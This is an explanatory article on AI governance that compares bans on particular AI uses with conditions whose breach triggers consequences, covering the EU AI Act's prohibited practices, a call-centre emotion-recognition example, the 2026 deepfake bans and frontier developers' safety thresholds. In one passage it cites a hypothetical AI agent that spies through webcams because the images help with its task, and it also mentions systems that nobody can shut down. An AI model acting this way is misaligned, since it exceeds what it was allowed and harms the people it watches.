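# Breach-triggered redlines and use-based prohibitions in AI governance

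## Two kinds of rule: banned uses and conditions that must not be breached

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that guide how people build and use AI. Most of it manages risk by letting firms proceed once they have taken steps such as running tests, keeping records or informing users. A smaller part sets limits that nobody may cross. These limits take two forms, which people often call "red lines" without distinguishing between them.

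A use-based prohibition, or use ban, forbids a particular application of AI, regardless of what the system can do. Social scoring is the usual example. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) describes it as giving citizens a secret score for their compliance with norms the government has set. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids social scoring, but a model that could calculate such scores remains lawful for other work.

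A breach-triggered redline is a limit that a developer or deployer crosses by failing to meet a stated condition, which triggers a set consequence, such as having to withhold the system from release or stop training it. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), a brief for the Indian organisation IT for Change, proposes a labour redline under which nobody should deploy an AI system without a verifiable account of labour conditions along the chain of firms that produced it. This would apply whatever the system's purpose, so neither a tool for reading X-rays nor a tool for writing advertisements could be deployed if the account were missing.

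AI policy has used conditions of this sort before. Randolph and Rotenberg cite Biden administration guidance directing US federal agencies to decommission AI systems affecting people's safety or rights if they fell short of minimum practices. They also argue that an impact assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in a "no go", as environmental assessments routinely can.

### The five parts of a rule

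Whoever writes a rule of either kind has to settle five things. The two examples settle them differently.

| Part | Ban on social scoring | No deployment without labour disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule governs | One application of AI | The way a system comes to be made |
| What counts as a breach | Someone scores people in the forbidden way | The disclosure is missing, or nobody can verify it |
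| Who must obey | Those who supply or run the scoring | Any firm that wants to deploy, and through it the firm's suppliers |
| Who detects a breach | An authority, usually after the fact | Whoever checks the disclosure before deployment |
| What follows | A penalty for the offender | The system stays out of use until the disclosure exists |

The entries depend on one another. A labour breach can happen long before a product is deployed, and often in another country, so a rule about labour needs an inspector who can investigate the supply chain. A secret score may be discovered only after people are already subject to it. Shobhit S. and Sanjay name no inspector in their labour disclosure proposal, though they do ask for independent audits of ecological disclosures.

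The last row can't separate the two kinds of rule merely by whether a breach has consequences, because breaching a use ban has consequences too. A city that runs a forbidden social score has broken a rule and faces a penalty, so every ban is "breach-triggered" in a loose sense.

The two kinds of rule differ in what a breach affects and when they take effect. Suppose the city built its score on a general-purpose model. The city has acted unlawfully and must stop using the score, but a hospital using the same model can continue. If the model's developer never produced the labour disclosure, the hospital loses the model too, although its own use is blameless, because the condition governs the system and its production. A use ban typically takes effect when somebody uses a system for the forbidden purpose or offers it for that purpose, whereas a condition can take effect before training, before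 release, or years into deployment if the facts change.

Banning a use and banning a product have nearly the same result when the product does only one thing, such as software that exists solely to compute social scores. The results are very different for models that can do thousands of things, and most of the current argument is about those models.

### The AI value chain

"Who must obey" makes sense only against the AI value chain, the sequence of actors from the mine to the user. In rough order of production the links are:

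1. Mining companies extract the minerals that go into chips and other hardware.
2. Data workers label images, transcribe audio and screen violent material, often for subcontractors several steps removed from the company that wants the data.
3. Data centre operators supply computing power, drawing on land, water and electricity.
4. Model developers train and test the model.
5. Product companies build the model into software for a particular job.
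6. Deployers, such as a hospital or a police force, put the software to work.
7. Users operate it, and other people live with its decisions.

The order is a simplification. Data workers, for instance, come back in after release, when companies need people to review what a model produces.

EU law calls a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name a provider, and one that uses a system professionally a deployer. It also has a separate category for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. Several firms may stand between such a model and the harm somebody does with it, and people disagree about which of them a rule should address.

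*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues for regulating the uses of AI. A regulator needs an objective, and a model that drafts letters, writes code and generates pictures offers no single one. Sector-specific frameworks already cover many of the individual uses, so model-level rules may be misguided. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) present the opposing case in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a survey of rules in jurisdictions with no frontier developer. They point out that dangerous abilities arise in training, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that examining one application does not reveal them.

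Both observations seem right. The main question is whether the harm varies with the use. Discrimination in hiring does, so a regulator who wants to prevent it needs to know about hiring. Help with building a biological weapon is similarly harmful whichever product provides it.

Shobhit S. and Sanjay raise a different objection to downstream rules. They argue that mainstream governance concentrates on deployment and leaves mines, annotation firms and data centres largely unexamined. A use ban cannot cover those parts of the supply chain, because nothing that happens there is a use of AI.

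### Why "red line" causes confusion

The phrase "red line" was in use before it was applied to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) connects it with the regimes against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition, not just management. Scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for red lines in AI development at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The phrase has stayed in use, and in September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Uses of the phrase have differed a good deal in what the lines are meant to separate.

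For rights groups, "red lines" mostly means prohibitions on certain kinds of system and use, as in Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Computer scientists added limits on a system's own behaviour. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (March 2025), nine members of the Forum's council on the future of AI distinguished unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. An unacceptable use is something a human does with the technology, while an unacceptable behaviour is an action the system itself must never take, even when a user asks for help with something legitimate. Their example is an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) spying through webcams because the pictures would help with the task.

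*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, pairs the two kinds of rule more closely. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance applies to deployers and users, who may not set a system to watch a public square even if it is able to. A behavioural red line governs how the system is designed, so that an agent refuses to track a householder's neighbours even if the householder is worried about burglars or tries to trick it.

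The two kinds of rule call for different enforcement. Measures can be ex ante, applied before release or harm, or ex post, applied afterwards. The council members expected limits on use to be enforced mostly ex post, through penalties, as limits on human conduct generally are. For limits on AI behaviours, they wanted a mixture that depends on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent. Ex ante measures include registration, licensing and certification. A certifier might require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated setting.

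The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known document to use the phrase, followed six months later. Its organisers, chiefly the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". (In late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).) The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They give examples of each but endorse none.

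Some of the examples don't fit the category they are listed under. The list of uses includes nuclear launch decisions and social scoring, but also a demand that AI products for children undergo a child-rights assessment before release, which is a condition on deployment rather than a ban on a use. The list of behaviours includes prohibitions on developing systems that nobody can immediately shut down and on releasing cyber-offensive agents without control, but it is companies that develop and release systems. The organisers also define "behaviours" as what AI systems *can* do, whereas the Forum's council meant what systems must not do. These differ because a model may know how to write malicious code but reliably decline to do it.

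Other writers use "red line" to mean a trigger. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, a red line is a threshold at which developers or governments respond on a large scale, and the researchers interviewed were divided on whether that would work. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a record of a closed discussion among 76 experts, uses the phrase in nearly all of these senses. It covers uses, behaviours and capabilities, and includes a proposal for milestones that would automatically tighten restrictions.

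Shobhit S. and Sanjay use the term "redlines" most broadly. They start with baselines, which are minimum conditions on matters such as labour, ecology and public accountability that must hold along the whole value chain. Their redlines cover both prohibited uses and the "limits that arise when baseline conditions are breached". A system can therefore become unacceptable because of how it was made, even if it works perfectly and nobody misuses it.

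### Prohibitions on uses, capabilities and outcomes

Dividing prohibitions into behaviours and uses works poorly for actual law. Legislatures regulate people and companies, so almost every prohibition would fall under "uses". Schwab and colleagues give this reason for adopting a finer scheme, which sorts prohibitions by what they target. A use prohibition targets an application regardless of what the system can do, a capability prohibition targets what the system can do regardless of how anyone uses it, and an outcome prohibition targets a harmful result regardless of design or intent.

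For example, a legislator could attack sexual imagery of children in all three ways. A use prohibition makes it an offence to generate such images with AI, and police enforce it against the person who does so. A capability prohibition forbids publicly available models from being able to generate them, so somebody must test each model before release. Experts discussed this line in The Future Society's session. An outcome prohibition applies when the images appear, whoever or whatever caused them to, and the authorities then depend on incident reports and on liability for those responsible. Schwab and colleagues likewise generally link uses to conduct enforcement, capabilities to ex ante evaluation, and outcomes to incident reporting and liability.

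Only the capability version can work before any image exists. It is also the most scientifically demanding, because a tester has to show that a model *cannot* do something, and a clever prompt may prove the tester wrong a week later.

Of the 127 existing prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. The researchers left out the United States, China and all defence rules, so the counts are not global. Still, the countries in the sample have mostly legislated on uses, while the international campaign focuses largely on capabilities.

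Baselines fit this scheme badly. A rule about the wages of data workers concerns how the system is produced, not its uses, its capabilities or the results of running it, so any classification that starts from the finished product will leave it out.

### Crossing a threshold and breaching a condition

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra duties begin. Legislators sometimes use the amount of training computation as a proxy for ability. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must test it adversarially and report serious incidents. The provider does not breach the Act by training such a model, but does if it skips the tests.

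Companies have written the same structure into their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's policy for models with a critical level of cyber-offensive ability, which is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. Both rules depend on safeguards as well as on what a model can do.

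Let U mean that someone uses the system for a banned purpose, C that the model has a certain dangerous capability, S that the required safeguards are in place, and B that a baseline condition holds.

| Rule | Forbidden when |
|---|---|
| Use ban | U |
| Capability prohibition | C |
| Capability threshold with duties | C and not S |
| Baseline | not B |

A developer can comply with the rules in the lower two rows by supplying what is missing. Extra care does not make a banned use lawful, and under a capability prohibition the developer can only remove the capability or prevent access to the model.

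Grouping thresholds and baselines as "breach-triggered redlines" is an analytical choice that neither camp has asked for. Shobhit S. and Sanjay see the emphasis on AI safety as part of the problem because they think it confines governance to technical and often speculative risks. The grouping also describes little existing law. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition in their sample that takes effect at a defined capability threshold.

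Grouping the two helps because they share a form and so raise the same questions about proof, responsibility and remedy. It also narrows the dispute. A developer that has promised to stop work when safeguards are missing can hardly object to labour baselines by arguing that no condition should ever stop a product. It has to argue about whether bad working conditions are grave enough to keep a system off the market, and whether anyone can measure them reliably across a dozen subcontractors.

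Those arguments may well succeed in particular cases, because the likeness is only partial. Testers look for a capability in the model itself, but no test of the model will show what an annotator in Nairobi earned. The remedies also differ. A company can add a missing safeguard before anyone is harmed, but a developer that publishes its labour records late fixes only the failure to disclose, because the workers have already done the work on whatever terms they had.

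## How a ban on a use is written

A ban on a use has to be precise enough for a company to apply it to its own product, and a slogan such as "no social scoring" is too vague for that. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is among the most detailed bans of this kind in force. It lists practices that companies and public bodies may not carry out in the EU, however carefully they do so, and most of it has applied since 2 February 2025.

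García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, describes the Act's list of banned practices as an irrebuttable presumption. The legislators decided in advance that these practices have no acceptable use, so a firm can't escape a ban by showing that its own system did some good. But the presumption applies only when every element of a ban is present, and several elements concern harm, so a firm can still argue about harm when disputing them.

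The original list has eight entries. In plain words, and following the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), they are:

| Practice | Forbidden when | Written exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deception | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques distort behaviour, by design or in effect, and significant harm results or is likely | None |
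| Exploiting vulnerability | A system does the same by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation | None |
| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personal traits leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour | None |
| Predicting crime | A system rates a person's risk of offending solely from a profile or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts about a crime |
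| Scraping faces | A tool collects faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for a facial recognition database | None |
| Inferring emotions | The people concerned are at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | A system uses a person's bodily data to infer race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, including for police |
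| Live biometric identification | Police identify people remotely, in real time, in places open to the public | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and prevention of specific threats |

The guidelines are the fullest account of how the Commission would apply each ban, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, and the Commission expects authorities to decide case by case.

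### The elements of a ban

Most of the bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. A company places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, whether paid or free, and online access counts. It puts a system into service when it supplies it to the first deployer or starts using one it built for itself. "Use" covers everything afterwards, including misuse the supplier did not foresee. Because it names all three acts, one ban can apply to both a software firm and its customers.

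The middle category, putting a system into service, has an unclear boundary. The Commission includes in-house development in it, but the Act exempts research and testing before release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* asks for clarification on this point, which matters to any firm building a system only for its own use.

Unlike the other bans, the ban on live biometric identification covers only use, so a company may sell a system that police may not use in most circumstances. García Majado finds no clear reason for the difference. One possible reason is that police may use such systems in exceptional cases, so someone has to be able to supply them. But the ban on emotion recognition also has exceptions, and legislators still restricted supply.

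Some bans also specify a technique. The scraping ban covers only "untargeted" collection, so it does not apply to a tool that searches for pictures of one suspect. It also does not apply to tools that collect voices.

Other bans depend on a purpose or an effect. Manipulation is unlawful if its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour, so a firm can breach the ban with a chatbot it never meant to be deceptive. The scraping ban depends on what the images are for. The European Commission does not regard a collection of face images as a facial recognition database if they were gathered to train a model that generates images of fictitious people.

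Whether a use is banned can also depend on the setting, as with emotion recognition at work. Exceptions come last and exclude uses that meet every other element of the ban.

Many of these elements came out of bargaining. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned social scoring only by public authorities, but the final text also covers private companies. In contrast, bargaining narrowed the ban on crime prediction. According to García Majado, the European Parliament wanted it to include predictions based on where people live or on their past offences, but several member states were already using predictive tools. The final text contains the word "solely", so a system that supports an officer's assessment of verifiable facts about a crime is lawful.

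### A call centre that infers emotions from voices

Suppose a call centre buys software that listens to calls and reports when somebody sounds angry. The emotion ban applies only if four things are true:

1. Somebody supplies or uses the system. The vendor does the first and the call centre the second. A clause in the vendor's contract forbidding the monitoring of staff would not excuse a call centre that went ahead anyway.
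2. The system infers emotions. The European Commission reads "emotions" broadly, and a vendor gains nothing by saying that its product detects an angry "attitude". The inference must rest on biometric data, meaning data derived from a person's body or behaviour. A voice qualifies.
3. The people concerned are at work or in education. "Workplace" includes virtual and temporary ones, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees.
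4. No medical or safety reason applies.

The call centre is in breach if the software reports on the agents, because all four conditions are then met. If it reports on the customers instead, the third condition is not met, even though the model and microphone can be the same. The Commission gives both examples and adds that tracking customers' anger could help staff cope with difficult callers.

Small changes to the product alter the answer again:

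| What the call centre does | Under the emotion ban | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Reports agents' anger to managers | Forbidden | All elements are present |
| Gives agents the results for their own training | Allowed | The results stay away from HR and do not affect anyone's job |
| Infers applicants' excitement during job interviews | Forbidden | Recruitment counts as the workplace |
| Infers agents' mood from transcripts | Allowed | Written text is not biometric data |
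| Logs raised voices and draws no conclusion | Allowed | A raised voice is not in itself an emotion |
| Measures agents' stress to prevent burnout | Forbidden | The medical exception does not reach general wellbeing |

The legislators singled out work and education because of the imbalance of power. A call-centre agent who objects to the software may put their job at risk, whereas an annoyed customer can usually hang up. This distinction is reasonable for a shop's helpline, but less so for a benefits office, where the caller may need the money.

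García Majado makes a broader objection. The legislators also justified the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and that people express feelings differently across cultures, but those problems would apply wherever it is used. The imbalance of power is even greater at borders and in police stations, which Parliament tried unsuccessfully to include in the ban.

Customers have other protection, because the Act treats emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, which brings duties such as ensuring data quality and human oversight. But EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the EU for postponing many of the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. Until then customers must rely mainly on transparency rules, data protection law and the ban on manipulation, which could apply if a lender's call centre detected distress and used it to push a vulnerable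 caller into a ruinous loan.

Software meant to analyse customers on a telephone call may also analyse the agent. The European Commission discusses a similar problem at football stadiums, where cameras used to detect aggressive spectators also film the security staff. It places such systems outside the ban because they do not target staff, provided that the operator tries to avoid screening staff and ensures that they face no adverse consequences if they are screened. By the same reasoning, a call centre should separate the two sides of the call and discard the agent's.

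The medical and safety exception would help this call centre very little. The Commission expects systems for therapeutic use to be medical devices certified under EU rules. It allows emotion recognition that assists an employee with autism, but not a system that screens the workforce for depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a bank could not monitor its agents' voices to catch fraud. An employer may measure stress where a lapse would be dangerous, as with heavy machinery or hazardous chemicals, but must first consider less intrusive means and may not use the measurements to judge performance. If the exception were read more broadly, almost any employer could use it by calling its monitoring a wellbeing programme.

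### The 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package intended mainly to simplify the AI Act, added two practices to Article 5. Its text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. The additions apply from 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

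Neither ban was in the Commission's original proposal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces them to the negotiating positions the Council (which represents the member states) and the Parliament each took in March 2026. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) credits a scandal and a coalition of 57 members of Parliament.

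The first new ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting the person in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It does not cover cartoonish depictions, or edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown.

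The second ban covers child sexual abuse material as an earlier EU directive defines it, regardless of consent. The only exception is for people with a legal defence for handling the material, such as police investigators or testers checking whether a system complies.

On a first reading both look like ordinary use bans. But a further paragraph limits them differently for providers and deployers. A deployer breaches them only by using a system *for the purpose* of making the forbidden material. A provider breaches them by supplying a system in either of two situations:

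- Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification to obtain, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second situation has the form of a breach-triggered redline, "C and not S" in the earlier notation, because the system can produce the material and the safeguards are missing. The provider can cure the breach by adding safeguards, which would not work for a product made to undress people without their consent. The legislators also state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, so it is not a capability prohibition.

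The two halves of the rule can give different answers for the same product:

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses an app made for undressing people without consent | In breach | In breach |
| Someone undresses a colleague with a general image generator that has weak safeguards | In breach | In breach |
| Someone tricks a generator that has adequate safeguards | Not in breach, if it corrects misuse that comes to light | In breach |
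| An agency makes car advertisements with the weakly protected generator | In breach | Not in breach |

The last row differs from the labour redline in the previous section, under which a hospital would lose a model because of how the developer produced it. The advertising agency may lose access to a defective generator even if it uses it lawfully, because the Act lets national authorities take unsafe AI products off the market, as Euronews (2026) reported in May.

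The people using these tools will often be private individuals, whom the Act exempts from a deployer's duties when their activity is purely personal. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, criminal activity does not count as purely personal. Someone who uses such a tool to undress a classmate for amusement may therefore come under the ban if doing so is a crime in the country concerned.

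The European Union's examples of adequate safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards should match the state of the art and make the material demonstrably less likely to appear. An app intended for making intimate images of consenting adults needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told Euronews that platforms would restrict certain prompts, much as ChatGPT and Grok already refuse some requests.

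In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission had already asked makers of general-purpose systems to guard against foreseeable prohibited uses. For these two practices, lacking such safeguards is now part of the offence.

### Texas, UNESCO and the AI Now Institute

Texas builds its bans around intent. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal result does not by itself prove that intent. It also forbids them to develop or deploy AI in a way intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. One provision on child abuse images and unlawful sexual deepfakes applies only if producing or distributing them is the developer's *sole* intent.

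Texas's sole-intent test protects a company that makes a general tool from liability for what a stranger does with it, and a small developer can know its own intentions without hiring an auditor. But sole intent is hard to prove. A general image generator has many purposes, so its maker would rarely be liable under the test, even if it knew that people were using the tool to undress others in images and did nothing, though it could be in breach of EU law. Like the European Commission's 2021 proposal, Texas's ban on social scoring applies to government bodies but not to private companies.

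The 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, calls on the 193 states that adopted it not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This one-sentence prohibition lists no specific acts and makes no exception for police. The EU has no ban on "mass surveillance" by that name, and the nearest equivalents are its bans on scraping faces and on live identification. UNESCO could write its prohibition this broadly because the recommendation is not binding. A state that disagrees about whether its camera network amounts to mass surveillance risks criticism but no penalty.

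The AI Now Institute, a US research group, wants binding rules that are almost as short. Its *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* contains eleven proposals, one of which reads "AI cannot be used for emotion-detection systems". Applied literally to the call centre, this rule would end emotion monitoring of customers as well as agents, even when done by analysing transcripts. It would also prohibit using such a system to help an employee with autism.

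The other proposals cover:

- social scoring;
- setting prices or wages with surveillance data;
- denying health insurance claims;
- selling data from the monitoring of workers to outside vendors;
- replacing public school teachers;
- sexual and election deepfakes;
- grooming and sexually exploiting minors;
- predictive policing;
- military applications;
- helping to extract oil, gas and coal.

Some of these bans would need much more drafting. It is unclear whether a school that buys tutoring software and then leaves two teaching vacancies unfilled has replaced teachers with AI. A ban on military applications could cover an army's payroll software along with its weapons. The rule on workers' data governs the sale of that data, whether or not anyone uses AI.

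The AI Now Institute defends the short form by arguing that clear prohibitions establish the public's right to decide whether and where anyone uses AI. The list is a campaign proposal, and a legislature adopting it could add definitions. But the legislature would then face the choices that produced Article 5: whether the ban covers customers, whether to allow medical uses, and how to treat the police.

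### Redesigning a product around the elements

When the elements of a ban are precise, a firm can work out what it may do and how to get as close as possible to what it may not do. A call centre that isn't allowed to analyse its agents' voices can transcribe their calls and analyse the words instead, and managers may end up with much the same report on each agent's mood.

This workaround depends on the ban covering only systems that use biometric data, but the ban's wording contains no such limit. It refers to systems that "infer emotions of a natural person". The European Commission read the limit into the ban to make it consistent with the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. A court could decide otherwise, so a firm that relies on the limit is taking some risk.

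Elsewhere the Commission tries to close such gaps. A company might scrape images of one group's faces, then another's, until it had nearly everyone's. Each search would be targeted, but the Commission would treat the whole as untargeted because the result is the same as that of untargeted scraping. However, the ban on predicting whether individuals will commit crimes generally does not cover systems that predict crime by place, even though people in a heavily policed district may be personally affected.

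The Commission argues for reading these bans narrowly because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and so bring the Act's highest fines. A firm facing such fines should be able to tell in advance whether it is in breach. Redesigning a system can also achieve what the legislator wanted. For example, a scraper changed to look only for one trafficking victim no longer collects everyone else's face. The transcript workaround is different, because an employer still judges agents by their supposed feelings and the agents are no freer to refuse. So it seems fairer to judge a workaround by whether the original harm remains than to treat all workarounds as evasion.

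The new rule on sexual imagery relies much more on open standards. A requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is hard to circumvent, because what counts as adequate rises as the technology improves, but this also makes it hard to plan for. Ireland supported the new ban during the negotiations but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, tells the firms it advises that the 2025 guidelines do not cover the additions. The Commission is consulting on new draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers must comply for at least the first month without final guidance.

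The legislators accepted this uncertainty partly to protect lawful products. A ban on every system *able* to produce such images might have removed most image generators from the market, while a ban only on apps *intended* for the purpose would have let careless providers of general-purpose systems continue as before.

### Exceptions for police and national security

The ban on live biometric identification is narrow even before its exceptions. It covers police who identify people in real time in public places, but not private companies that do the same or police who run recorded footage through a similar system the next day, although other rules may apply to both. Parliament proposed banning live identification in public places for everyone and allowing searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. According to García Majado, the final law included neither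 proposal.

Within that area, police may still use live identification to look for victims of certain crimes and for missing people, to prevent specific threats such as a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed offences. National law must authorise this, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. The argument for these exceptions is that an absolute ban would stop police from using a working tool to find an abducted child. That is a strong argument for some exception, but a weaker explanation of why police need advance permission while the ban does not cover a private firm scanning a shopping centre at all.

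The legislators feared that live identification would make people feel constantly watched and that its errors would fall unequally on different groups. Neither problem is limited to policing. García Majado does not demand a ban everywhere, but asks why the same risk is unacceptable in one setting and weighed against benefits in another.

National security is a much larger gap because the exclusion removes a system from the whole Act. It applies when someone supplies or uses a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor gathering intelligence for a security agency. In the European Commission's example, Article 5 does not apply to an agency using live identification to gather intelligence. If the police later use the system for an ordinary investigation, the Act applies to that use, and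 a company selling one product for both purposes has to comply from the start.

EU legislators had limited room here, because member states retain responsibility for their own national security. The Commission adds that a government cannot escape EU law merely by calling something national security, and it cites court rulings that road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. But someone has to challenge the government's claim, and people scanned by an intelligence service may never find out. UNESCO and the AI Now Institute make no exception for national security, but UNESCO's text does not bind states, and the AI Now Institute's list would need the consent of the governments whose armies and police it restricts.

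## How a limit on capability or behaviour is written

Unlike a ban on a use, a limit on capability often has to work while the model is still in the laboratory and nobody knows what people will do with it. The drafter has to work backwards from a harm to something that a tester can measure in the model. In full, this takes six steps. For biological weapons they might run as follows:

1. Name the harm, such as an attack with a known pathogen that kills a thousand people.
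2. Choose a capability that would enable it. If most would-be attackers fail at the laboratory work, the capability to worry about is guiding a novice through that work.
3. Choose a test. Novices could attempt a harmless version of the work, half of them with the model's help and half without.
4. Set a level below the danger point, because the model may improve after the test.
5. State the safeguards due at that level, such as filters on the model's answers and protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere).
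6. State what happens if the safeguards are missing. The developer might have to withhold the model or stop training it.

In the notation of the first section, this is "C and not S". Actual texts differ most on the test and the consequence. Many leave the test unspecified because a test that suits this year's models may be too easy for next year's. Some do not specify a consequence.

### From the Seoul commitments to the current frameworks

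Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, and sixteen companies adopted the idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies could define their thresholds for severe risk by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of deployment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the further condition that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments let the companies choose all the threshold levels and tests themselves.

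The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 followed the six steps closely. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, but only after putting the required safeguards in place and assessing the model again.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February 2026, sets out four thresholds in a table, with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. Under the recommendations, a developer whose model passes a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the harm in question will not follow. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendations unilaterally. It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would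 set the pace and the world might be less safe. It has made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do, and it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic's most exact threshold concerns the automation of AI research. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, models gain a factor of nine, and a year at double the rate would bring a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

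Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale operations by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that a model could hugely increase what human attackers achieve well before it automates anything. That seems a fair criticism of the second step, choosing a capability that would enable the harm, because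 a lesser capability might enable it too.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is built around "critical capability levels". To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Since April 2026 the framework has also included lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

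| Threshold | A model reaches it when | What is then due | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated AI research | It could replace the company's researchers, or automation doubles the pace of progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and published risk reports | No automatic stop; the chief executive and a designated officer decide |
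| OpenAI: High cyber capability | It automates whole attacks, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | No deployment |
| Google: first critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Protection of the weights, safeguards against misuse and a safety case | No release to outsiders until an internal body accepts the remaining risk |

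OpenAI has the firmest consequence of the three, but "sufficiently minimised" does not set a precise standard. Anthropic has the most exact threshold, but its consequence is the least certain.

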